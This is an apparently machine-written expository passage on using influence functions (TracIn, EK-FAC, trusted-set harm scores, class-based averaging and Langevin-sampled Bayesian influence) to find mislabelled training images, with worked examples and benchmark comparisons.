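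Schioppa and colleagues applied Arnoldi iteration to influence functions. Their method repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the Hessian to find the directions of strongest curvature, then projects every gradient onto those directions, where the Hessian is easy to invert. The directions need to be found only once, which suits self-influence, but the method discards any part of a gradient that lies outside them.

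EK-FAC relies on the fact that the gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. It first treats these two factors as independent, which lets it approximate the layer's curvature matrix with two smaller matrices. It then uses measured gradients to correct the curvature's size in each direction. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 weights, so its exact curvature matrix has 62.5 billion entries, but the two smaller matrices have only 250,000 each. However, EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and its directions still depend on the independence assumption. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that its error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their analysis assumes that EK-FAC's directions are exactly right, so it leaves out a likely source of error.

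Using only the last layer takes the least compute of any way to keep the inverse exact. With 512 features and ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights, and a computer can invert its damped Hessian directly. This treats the image's features as fixed. If memorising has already moved a mislabelled cat's features close to those of the dogs, the label "dog" is no longer unusual for those features.

### TracIn: squared gradients over the course of training

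Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian by asking a different question. Their method, TracIn, estimates how much the loss on one example fell whenever training used another. A step with learning rate $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla \ell(w, z)$, so it lowers the loss on example $z'$ by about $\eta\, \nabla \ell(w, z')^T \nabla \ell(w, z)$. If both are the same example, the product is the squared length of its gradient. Adding this up over $k$ saved checkpoints gives

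$$\text{TracIn}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \|\nabla \ell(w_i, z)\|^2$$

The single-step approximation is good. On MNIST, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. If each step used one example and the changes were exact, the scores of all training examples for one test image would add up to the total fall in that image's loss. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, real training uses larger batches and often other optimisers, so this property holds only roughly.

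For the last layer, the squared gradient length is $\|p - y\|^2 \|z\|^2$, where $z$ now stands for the image's feature vector. For the cat image in the first section, $\|p - y\|^2$ is 0.18 with the label "cat" and 1.02 with "dog". But the score also depends on the length of the feature vector, so a correctly labelled cat with the same probabilities and a feature vector 2.4 times as long would score as high as the mislabelled one.

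The choice of checkpoints also affects the score. In the five-number example, suppose $m$ starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway to the mean, so the first three checkpoints are 2, 3 and 3.5. With $\eta = 0.5$, the score is 127 for the 12 and 1.6 for each 2. If $m$ starts at 12 instead, the checkpoints are 8, 6 and 5, and the scores are 50.5 and 30.5 respectively. The scores differ even though the data and the minimum are the same, because TracIn depends on the path training takes to the minimum.

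Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from the period when the loss falls steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very start and the gradients are too small to add much after convergence. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint from epoch 30 revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the one from epoch 150 revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learns the classes at different times. Weighting all the checkpoints equally gave similar results to weighting them by the learning rate.

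### The original mislabelling experiments

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on 4,147 emails after flipping the spam label of a random 10%. They ranked the emails by self-influence and simulated a person who checks them in that order and corrects the flipped labels. Over 40 repeats, checking in this order found errors faster than ranking by training loss or checking at random. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, which meets the formula's assumptions much better than a deep network does.

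Pruthi and colleagues ran the test on images, training a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class to which an earlier network gave the highest probability. TracIn, applied to the last layer at checkpoints 30 epochs apart, placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and a third method, representer points, each placed less than 50% there. A reviewer who checked the 10,000 top-ranked images would therefore find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors with TracIn and fewer than 2,500 with either of the other methods.

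That comparison does not show that dropping the Hessian helps. The influence functions used only the final network, whose accuracy on the partly mislabelled training set was 99.6%, so it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. TracIn also used checkpoints from before the network had fitted those labels. On MNIST, where both methods covered all the layers, TracIn again did better, but the influence functions used a randomised approximation of the inverse Hessian.

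These results are now history, but later papers still copy the design of the experiments.

### Retests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, compared the older methods with one of their own on 1,000 images from each data set, with 10% of the labels flipped at random. They included TRAK, which compresses the gradients by random projection and then corrects for curvature in the smaller space. The AUCs were:

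| Data set | Influence function | TracIn | TRAK | Integrated Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10 | out of memory | 0.677 | 0.728 | 0.736 |

With only 100 wrong labels, an AUC near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the MNIST results are too uncertain to rank the methods. On CIFAR-10, an AUC of 0.677 means that, on average, about 290 of the 900 correctly labelled images rank above a mislabelled one. A network trained on 1,000 photographs has learned little about the classes, so this test is probably harder than cleaning the full data set.

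In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) mislabelled 20% of the examples. On MNIST, their method, f-INE, had an average recall only 0.05% higher than TracIn's, 3.83% higher than that of influence functions and 13.85% higher than TRAK's. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, f-INE and TracIn were again about equal, 14.04% ahead of influence functions and 10.21% ahead of TRAK. TRAK was clearly worse than TracIn on CIFAR-10 in this paper but better in the other paper. The two papers used different networks, numbers of images and noise rates, and any of these may matter more than the choice of method.

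Zhu and Cangelosi looked for natural errors instead. They ranked the original MNIST training images by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Errors are rare in MNIST, so this result is far better than chance, but it does not show how many errors are further down the list.

### Scores that change between training runs

An example's score can be high in one training run and low in the next. Panda and colleagues trained a network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The image that came first in one run had high influence in that run and much lower influence in the other, where it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected a noticeably different set of examples when the random order of the data changed.

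Averaging over runs reduces the noise but can hide a real difference between examples. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. Removing the first is better for someone who trains once, but removing the second is better for someone who trains many times and keeps the best network.

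They therefore define influence by how well one could tell, from a measurement such as the loss, whether the example was in the training set. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of wrongly concluding that it was missing, and $\beta$ the probability of failing to notice that it was. If the measurements follow bell curves of equal width, the influence is the distance between the curves in standard deviations:

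$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses half the cases, $\mu$ is 1.64. If it misses 95% of them, it is no better than guessing and $\mu$ is 0.

Estimating this directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without each example. f-INE uses the epochs of a single run instead. After each epoch, it measures how well the gradients of a random batch agree with the example's gradient, once with the example in the batch and once without. It subtracts the corresponding values measured on a second network to remove trends common to both networks. It then tries many thresholds for telling the two sets of measurements apart and keeps the $\mu$ with the largest magnitude.

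f-INE's definition accounts for variation between runs, but its algorithm measures variation between epochs. If a run happens to train on an image early, all its later epochs share that history. On CIFAR-10, the variance of f-INE's recall over three runs was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for TracIn, so its scores may be steadier, but three runs are too few to be sure. Since f-INE finds hardly any more wrong labels than TracIn, averaging TracIn over a few runs is a sensible alternative for anyone with enough compute.

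### Do the estimates have to match retraining?

Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates often fail to match the effect of removing an example and retraining a deep network. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute such mismatches to loss surfaces with many minima, to different starting parameters and to the course of optimisation. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 only partly counters this criticism, because their network was tiny and they did not retrain it from scratch.

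A different reply is that the formula answers another question. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question? (2022)* connects it to the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a change made to the trained network itself. To a first approximation, this is the change $\delta$ in the parameters that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T G\, \delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{n}\, g^T \delta$$

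The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training images, the second penalises moving the parameters, and the third rewards raising the loss on the chosen image. The solution is $\delta = \frac{1}{n}(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$, the damped influence formula. The score therefore measures how far the network's prediction on one image would move away from its label if its other predictions stayed roughly the same. This measure makes sense for a network that has not converged, but it does not predict the effect of deleting the image and retraining from scratch.

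Detecting mislabelled examples may not require an accurate prediction of what removing them would do. Yang and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of 5,000 MNIST images and compared the losses on test images with those predicted by adding up the influence scores. The rank correlation was only 0.10 for influence functions and 0.14 for TracIn, yet self-influence detected mislabelled MNIST images with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.853, respectively. Zhu and Cangelosi measured a correlation of 0.50 on MNIST, so the agreement depends heavily on the set-up. A person cleaning a data set can use self-influence to decide which images to check first, but must retrain the network to measure the effect of the cleaning.

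Other critics reject the removal of a single example as the standard. Pruthi and colleagues note that deleting one of two near-identical images may have no effect, although the two together matter. Yang and colleagues add that the formula gives zero influence to any example the model fits perfectly, because it in effect compares the given label with the network's current prediction, and the two are then the same. Integrated Influence instead compares the label with the network's prediction after one step that raises the example's loss. It adds up the influence as the target moves from that prediction to the given label. This addresses the problem of fitted labels in principle, but the gains over the next best method were only 0.016 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10.

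### Newer ways to handle curvature

Rao, Jiang and Xu (2025), in *SG-OIF*, update the inverse-Hessian products during training rather than computing them at the end. For each of a small set of reference examples with gradient $g$, they keep a vector $\phi$ that should equal $H^{-1}g$ and correct it as training goes on:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \rho\,(g - H\phi)$$

The remaining error, $g - H\phi$, shows how far to trust the result. The reference example's influence scores get half weight if the error's length is half the permitted tolerance, and zero weight if it exceeds the tolerance. This guards against the huge scores that a bad approximation of the inverse can produce. On CIFAR-10 with 20% asymmetric noise, Rao and colleagues report that about 91% of the top 1% of flagged examples were mislabelled, compared with 78% for TracIn. These figures need confirmation, because the paper gives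 the computation required on CIFAR-100 as 0.98 times the baseline in one table and 1.26 times in another.

A simpler correction gives each layer its own weight. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, argue that the usual substitutes for the Hessian are too inexact to show which parameters matter, and that using only the last layer is an arbitrary choice. They learn the weights without knowing which labels are wrong. The method takes the highest-scoring training examples for each of 1,000 separate images and adjusts the weights so that these stand out more clearly from the rest. This usually takes less than a minute once the gradients are available. On 50,000 ImageNet images with 10% of the labels corrupted, the AUCs for finding the wrong labels were:

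| Network | TracIn | TracIn, weighted | TRAK | TRAK, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.544 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.677 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.713 | 0.836 | 0.801 | 0.835 |

The weights helped in every case, and with them TracIn matched TRAK on the vision transformer without any correction for curvature. Choosing the right layers can therefore matter as much as approximating the Hessian. But the unweighted TracIn score for ResNet-18 was barely better than chance, far worse than the early results on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that Li, Le and colleagues describe a simplified TracIn that uses a single gradient product instead of a sum over checkpoints. Such a score describes the loss around only one setting of the parameters, a limitation that sampling with Langevin dynamics is meant to overcome.

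## Ranking examples by the harm they do to a trusted set

Self-influence is high for any example the network could not have predicted from the others, including unusual images with correct labels. A more direct test is whether training on an example makes the network worse on a trusted set, a small set of examples whose labels someone has verified.

### The procedure and its sign

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, define an example's influence on a validation set as the loss after retraining without the example minus the loss before. Removing a harmful example lowers the loss, so its influence is negative. Other papers reverse the sign, and Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, call the choice arbitrary. Here, harm means the fall in trusted loss that removal would bring,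 so a wrong label should have a positive score. The influence formula gives

$$\text{harm}(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \bar g^T H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the training example's loss with its given label, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the trusted examples.

1. Train the network on the noisy data, leaving the trusted examples out.
2. Compute $\bar g$, then approximate $H^{-1}\bar g$ once.
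3. Multiply the result by the gradient of each training example and reverse the sign.
4. Sort the examples by harm and inspect them from the top.

Unlike self-influence, this ranking needs only one inverse-Hessian product for the whole training set. A sign error would put the mislabelled examples at the bottom of the list. A researcher can check for one by holding back a few dozen trusted images, mislabelling them on purpose and seeing whether they score high.

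### An example with two weights

Take a classifier with weights $w = (1, -1)$ that gives an image with features $x$ the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$ of being a cat, and otherwise calls it a dog. Its loss has the gradient $(p - y)x$, where $y$ is 1 for the label "cat" and 0 for "dog". A typical cat has the features (2, 1) and a typical dog (1, 2). The trusted set contains one of each, with gradients (−0.54, −0.27) and (0.27, 0.54). Leaving out $1/n$ and the Hessian, the harm done by three training images is:

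| Training image | Gradient | Harm to trusted cat | Harm to trusted dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical cat, labelled "cat" | (−0.54, −0.27) | −0.36 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| typical cat, labelled "dog" | (1.46, 0.73) | 0.98 | −0.79 | 0.10 |
| cat that looks like a dog, labelled "cat" | (−0.73, −1.46) | −0.79 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The wrong label's gradient points exactly opposite to the trusted cat's, so a training step on the wrong label raises the loss on the trusted cat. The step also lowers the loss on the trusted dog, because it pushes the prediction for every image towards "dog", and the two effects mostly cancel.

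The dog-like cat is correctly labelled but has the same average harm score as the mislabelled cat. Its features (1, 2) are those of a typical dog, and the trusted set contains no cats like it. Adding one verified dog-like cat to the trusted set changes the original dog-like cat's score to −0.83 and the mislabelled cat's to 0.78.

### Three estimators and three measured behaviours

A training example can harm quantities other than the trusted loss. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the trusted loss with two others, which they call behaviours. The first, the target logit, is the network's raw score for the verified class. The second, the hard margin, is the target logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

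They trained a ResNet-18 for 40 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise and kept 5,000 others, 500 per class, as the trusted set. They paired each behaviour with three estimators. GradSim multiplies the gradients of the final network, TracIn adds up such products over checkpoints ten epochs apart, and LiSSA approximates the inverse Hessian. All three used only the last block of layers and the output layer. At 20% noise, the averages over three training runs were:

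| Estimator | Behaviour | Average precision | AUC | Precision in top 1% | Precision in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | trusted loss | 0.401 | 0.653 | 0.843 | 0.511 |
| GradSim | target logit | 0.345 | 0.598 | 0.995 | 0.389 |
| GradSim | hard margin | 0.402 | 0.638 | 0.899 | 0.514 |
| TracIn | trusted loss | 0.349 | 0.501 | 0.810 | 0.537 |
| TracIn | target logit | 0.602 | 0.716 | 0.970 | 0.831 |
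| TracIn | hard margin | 0.468 | 0.604 | 0.902 | 0.704 |
| LiSSA | trusted loss | 0.535 | 0.759 | 0.964 | 0.651 |
| LiSSA | target logit | 0.421 | 0.642 | 0.995 | 0.492 |
| LiSSA | hard margin | 0.587 | 0.742 | 0.992 | 0.781 |
| random order | | 0.198 | 0.497 | 0.194 | 0.197 |

Replacing the trusted loss with the target logit raised TracIn's average precision from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421. A reviewer who checked TracIn's top 4,500 images would find about 3,700 of the 9,000 wrong labels with the target logit and about 2,400 with the trusted loss. The best choice also depends on how many images the reviewer can check. GradSim with the target logit was almost perfect over the first 450 images but worse than either alternative over the first 4,500.

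TracIn with the trusted loss had an AUC no better than chance, although 81% of the examples in its top 1% were mislabelled. The rest of its ranking must therefore have placed wrong labels too low. Mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, so some probably received strongly negative harm scores.

The target logit probably helps TracIn because it counts all trusted images more evenly. The gradient of the trusted loss at the logits is $p - y$, which almost vanishes for an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently, so a few badly classified trusted images can dominate the average. The gradient of the target logit is 1 for the verified class and 0 for the others, however confident the network is. This does not explain why LiSSA did worse with the target logit. Li, Zhao and colleagues give no rule for predicting the best pairing and recommend trying several.

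TracIn with the target logit was the best combination at every noise rate tested, with an average precision of 0.329 at 5% noise and 0.800 at 40%. Random ordering scores about 0.05 and 0.40 at those rates, so the improvement over chance is proportionally larger when errors are rare. The same combination also did best on three other networks, scoring between 0.647 and 0.801, while LiSSA's best score on each ranged from 0.237 to 0.421. Those networks trained for 100 epochs instead of 40, which may have hurt LiSSA more than TracIn because LiSSA uses only the final parameters.

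Two baselines compared images by the similarity of their features, ignoring the training images' labels, and did hardly better than chance. Multiplying one of these similarities by the training example's $p - y$ raised its average precision from 0.218 to 0.337. Adding information about the trusted behaviour did not raise it further.

Human labelling errors are harder to find this way. Ye and colleagues used a trusted set of 10,000 images and a ResNet-34 trained for 100 epochs. With the trusted loss, LiSSA and TracIn both had an AUC of 0.66 on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N. On CIFAR-100N, LiSSA had an AUC of 0.57 and TracIn 0.56. Using LiSSA at epoch 60 raised its AUC to 0.79 on the "Worst" labels but lowered it to 0.54 on CIFAR-100N.

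The paper's own method instead trains the finished network for another 1,000 steps on the trusted images, steering towards parameters around which the trusted loss stays low. It then computes a form of self-influence, $g^T H_V^{-1} g$, where $H_V$ is the Hessian of the trusted loss. The AUC was 0.965 on the "Worst" labels and 0.908 on CIFAR-100N. Ordinary training on the trusted images gave 0.959 and 0.898, so most of the gain does not depend on the steering. In these tests, further training on the trusted set worked far better than ranking examples by the harm they do to it.

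### A different question or a worse approximation

Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that two influence methods may rank the same images differently because they measure different quantities. One might estimate how much the trusted loss would fall if an image were removed and the network retrained. Another might estimate how far one more training step on that image would lower the target logit. Each quantity is defined by the behaviour measured, the change made to the training data, and the training that follows the change. If two methods differ in any of these, their rankings can disagree even when both are exact. Approximation error is the gap between an estimate and the exact value of the same quantity.

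To separate the two, they used logistic regression on small images of clothing, for which they could compute exact answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| behaviour | loss and target logit | 0.408 |
| change to the data | removal and a very small extra weight | 0.980 |
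| change to the data | removal and a large extra weight | 0.771 |
| training afterwards | one step and five steps | 0.957 |
| training afterwards | one step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

The last row matters most for choosing a detector. TracIn uses single training steps and LiSSA uses the inverse Hessian, so their rankings can be almost unrelated even if neither is a poor approximation of its own target. Approximation error appeared when the quantity being estimated stayed the same, and it grew with the size of the step or of the extra weight.

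### Influence between classes

In the example with two weights, the harm to the trusted cat clearly identified the wrong label, but averaging it with the effect on the dog hid most of the signal. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) found a related problem in deep networks. Two correctly labelled examples of the same class almost always had a positive gradient product, so training on one helped the other. For examples of different classes, the products clustered around zero, and those further from zero were positive as often as negative.

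Their explanation starts from the last layer, where the gradient product of two examples is

$$\big[(p - y)^T (p' - y')\big]\,\big[z^T z'\big]$$

with $z$ and $z'$ the feature vectors. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and the network gives each correct label the probability $\alpha$ and divides the rest equally. The first bracket is then

$$\frac{K(1-\alpha)^2}{K-1} \ \text{for the same class}, \qquad -\frac{K(1-\alpha)^2}{(K-1)^2} \ \text{for different classes}$$

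With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.9$, these are 0.011 and −0.0012. The second value is so small that slight changes in the logits can reverse its sign. The sign of $z^T z'$ is also less predictable between classes than within one.

The derivation covers correct labels, but the same formula applies to a cat labelled "dog" that the network still recognises as a cat with probability 0.9. The first bracket is −0.100 with a trusted cat, +0.110 with a trusted dog and −0.001 with an image of each other class. Over a trusted set with equally many images of all ten classes, these values add up to zero. The average can reveal the error only because the mislabelled cat's features are more similar to those of other cats than to those of other classes. The signal is therefore weakest for plausible mistakes, such as labelling a cat "dog", because the two classes look alike.

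The remedy is to average the harm over each class of trusted examples separately and use the highest average as the score. This takes no extra gradient computations. In the example with two weights, a typical cat then scores 0.29 with the correct label and 0.98 with the wrong one. The dog-like cat also scores 0.98, so the remedy does not help separate hard images from mislabelled ones.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues tested the method on text and program code with two to five classes. With it, influence functions, plain gradient products and TracIn found more errors and varied less between runs. It did not improve cosine similarity, which divides each product by the lengths of both gradients. That division already prevents a few trusted examples with large gradients from dominating, but it also removes gradient size, which helps identify wrong labels. The gains have yet to be tested on image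 sets with ten or a hundred classes.

### Errors in one class: digits and chest X-rays

Sometimes the errors all affect one class, for example when annotators tend to overlook a disease. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) simulated this in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* with the MNIST digits 4 and 9. They relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, about 1,190 of the 11,791 training images, and trained a network with three convolutional layers. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, which treats each parameter separately.

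They averaged each training image's harm over the test images that the network had misclassified, rather than over a general trusted set. This focuses the score on the mistakes that the wrong labels may have caused. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (roughly 1,070) and 0.40% of the right ones (roughly 42), a precision of about 96%. However, choosing this threshold required knowing which labels were wrong, and the scale of the scores differs between networks.

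The method did less well on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays. The task was to recognise pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 and computed the Hessian for its last layer only. Wrongly labelled images again tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images scored just as high. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. This is weak evidence that the method finds wrong labels, because if a fifth of all images had wrong labels, a random list of ten would contain three or more about a third of the time.

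Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network had not fully learned the complex images, partly because they had excluded many scans, and that using only the last layer was too crude an approximation. Errors in the original X-ray labels may also have made the results look worse than they were.

### What the trusted set needs

A trusted set can be small. When Ye and colleagues reduced theirs from 10,000 images to 1,000, the AUC on the "Worst" labels fell from 0.658 to 0.648 for LiSSA and from 0.965 to 0.937 for their own method. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues varied the number of trusted examples per class from 10 to 1,000 and saw no clear trend. They suspect that correct examples of one class have such similar gradients that a few are enough to find the common direction. For human ratings of text, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that detection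 stopped improving at 50 to 100 verified examples.

How well a trusted set covers the classes matters more than its size. *SAGE* (2026) classifies CIFAR-100 images by their similarity to verified examples. Its accuracy was 52% with 22 verified examples, which cover about a fifth of the classes. It rose to 74% with 200 examples and fell to 69% with 500. These figures measure classification, not detection of wrong labels, but a harm score also depends on coverage. If the trusted set has no cats, the score can't directly measure the damage done by a mislabelled cat. Drawing 200 images at random from 100 equally common classes would miss about 13 classes, so it is better to draw a fixed number from each. The trusted images should also include unusual views and lookalikes, as the example of the dog-like cat showed.

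When harm is measured by the loss on the trusted set, even a small share of wrong labels in that set can badly distort the ranking. If the network assigns cat images a probability of 0.9 of being cats, the loss gradient at the cat logit is −0.1 for a trusted cat image with the correct label and +0.9 for one with a wrong label. The average gradient is therefore zero if one trusted cat image in ten is mislabelled. With more errors it becomes positive, and correctly labelled training images of cats look harmful. If the target logit is used instead of the loss, every trusted image has equal weight and the same errors weaken the signal only slightly. The risk is especially high when the trusted set consists of misclassified test images, because wrong test labels are concentrated among them.

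Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues measured the effect with a random part of the noisy training set in place of verified examples. Among the top 20% of flagged sentence pairs, 34% had wrong labels with the plain gradient product and 64% with the class-based version. In the top 5%, the figures were 75% and 74%.

Unverified labels are also a poor basis for choosing a detector's settings. According to *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), choosing these settings on a validation set with the same kinds of label errors as the training set gave no improvement over training without any cleaning.

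When reliable labels are unavailable, methods that don't need them may be the better choice. In *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, Jahagirdar, Wang and Jia (2024) adapted several methods for estimating the worth of training examples so that they work without a validation set. The adapted versions generally matched the originals and often did significantly better.

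## Sampling parameters with Langevin dynamics

The influence formula describes the loss surface by its slope and curvature at one point, the trained parameters. A deep network's loss surface is flat in most directions around that point, so the Hessian has no inverse. One can avoid the inverse by using Langevin dynamics to sample many nearby parameter settings and recording every training example's loss at each one. If an example's loss varies widely across settings that fit the rest of the data, few other examples support its label, and the label may be wrong.

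### Why the Hessian has no inverse

*GEX* proves a lower bound on the number of flat directions. If a network with $K$ outputs fits $n$ images exactly under squared error, its Hessian is a sum of $nK$ terms, one for each output on each image, and each term has curvature in only one direction. A network with 11 million parameters and 10 outputs that fits the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 exactly therefore has at most 500,000 curved directions and at least 10.5 million flat ones. For cross-entropy, *GEX* proves a similar result about a common approximation of the Hessian.

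The loss can constrain a parameter even at a point where the curvature is zero. Suppose the total training loss is $w^4$. The curvature at the minimum, $w = 0$, is zero, so the influence formula would divide by zero, yet moving $w$ to 2 raises the loss to 16. If we draw values of $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-w^4}$, nearly all of them lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and their variance is 0.34. Sampling gives a finite answer because it uses the loss itself rather than its curvature at one point. If the loss stays flat however far a parameter moves, the sampler needs an extra pull to keep that parameter near its trained value.

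### The Langevin update

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, draw parameters from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta R(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - \hat w\|^2\Big)$$

where $R$ is the mean training loss and $\hat w$ the trained parameters. Settings with a low training loss are likely, and settings far from $\hat w$ are unlikely. To sample from it, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It is gradient descent with added noise:

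$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z_k, w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - \hat w)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

Here $B_t$ is a random batch of $m$ examples, and $\xi_t$ is a vector of independent draws from the standard bell curve.

- The step size $\eta$ sets how far each step goes. The gradient part shrinks in proportion to $\eta$ but the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta}$, so small steps consist mostly of noise.
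- The noise stops the parameters from settling at the minimum. With less noise than the formula prescribes, the draws would crowd too closely around it.
- The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the training loss restrains the parameters. A lower $\beta$, meaning a higher temperature, lets them reach settings with a higher loss.
- The strength $\gamma$ of the pull towards $\hat w$ keeps the draws local. Without it, the parameters would drift away along the flat directions.

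In a direction where the mean training loss has curvature $\kappa$, the draws settle into a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta\kappa + \gamma)$. For CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 200, $\gamma$ to 10,000 and $\eta$ to 0.00001, with batches of 1,024 images. This gives a standard deviation of 0.01 in flat directions, but because the network has about two million parameters, a typical draw lies about 14 units from $\hat w$.

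Setting $n\beta$ to 200 makes the 47,500 training images count as 200. One benefit is that random differences between batches matter less. Suppose single-image gradients have a variance of 1 in some direction. With $n\beta$ = 47,500, the batches would add 5.5 times as much variance per step as the deliberate noise, and the sampler would draw from the wrong distribution. With $n\beta$ = 200, they would add about 0.01% as much variance as the deliberate noise.

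### From the distribution to an influence score

The local Bayesian influence function measures how the average of a quantity $\phi(w)$ over this distribution changes when one example gets more weight. Kreer and colleagues take the formula for this change from statistical physics, but the derivation is short. Let each example $i$ have a weight $u_i$, normally 1.

1. The average of $\phi$ is $A/Z$, where $A = \int \phi\, e^{-E}\,dw$, $Z = \int e^{-E}\,dw$ and $E(w) = \beta\sum_j u_j \ell_j(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w - \hat w\|^2$.
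2. Differentiating with respect to $u_i$ multiplies the integrand by $-\beta\ell_i$ in both $A$ and $Z$.
3. By the quotient rule, the derivative of the average is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$.
4. This equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \ell_i)$.

The constant $\beta$ does not affect a ranking, so the definition leaves it out. With the loss of example $j$ as the quantity,

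$$\text{BIF}(z_i, z_j) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

Self-influence is the case $i = j$, which gives minus the variance of the example's own loss. It is negative because adding weight to an example lowers its loss. To look for wrong labels, one sorts examples by the variance, largest first.

We can check this on the earlier example with the numbers 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. With $\beta = 1$ and no pull, the model's single parameter $m$ follows a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1/5. The variance of the loss is then 12.82 on the 12 and 0.82 on each 2, close to the 12.8 and 0.8 from the influence formula.

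The extra 0.02 comes from the curvature of each example's own loss. For small movements, the variance is roughly

$$g^T C g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_i C H_i C), \qquad C = (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

where $g$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of the example's own loss. Apart from a constant factor, the first term is the damped influence formula with $\lambda = \gamma/n\beta$. The second does not vanish when the gradient does, so even an example that the network fits perfectly can have a positive score. The CIFAR-10 settings correspond to $\lambda = 50$. That is heavy damping: directions with curvatures far below 50 all count about equally, as in a plain product of gradients.

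### A case with four draws

Suppose the sampler has drawn four settings of the parameters and recorded the losses of two training images:

| Image | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct label | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00015 |
| wrong label | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.15 | 1.0 | 0.606 |

The self-influences are −0.00015 and −0.606. At the first draw, the network fits both labels and the losses differ by only 0.04, but over all four draws the variances of the losses differ by a factor of 4,000. Kreer and colleagues' software divides by the number of draws minus one, which gives 0.0002 and 0.808 and does not change the order.

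They also offer a normalised version that replaces the covariance with a correlation, so that a few examples with highly variable losses don't dominate. This version can't distinguish examples by self-influence, because every loss has a correlation of 1 with itself.

Computing self-influence takes little memory, because it requires only a running mean and a running sum of squares for each example. The largest part of the computation is evaluating every example's loss at every draw. For 50,000 images and 400 draws, that takes 20 million forward passes, about as much computation as 130 epochs of training if a training step is equivalent to three forward passes per image.

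### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues tested whether the scores predict a network's test losses when it trains on different data. They computed scores for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, then trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the images. For each subset, they added up the scores of its images to predict the loss on every test image, and compared the order of the predictions with the order of the actual losses. They repeated the experiment five times.

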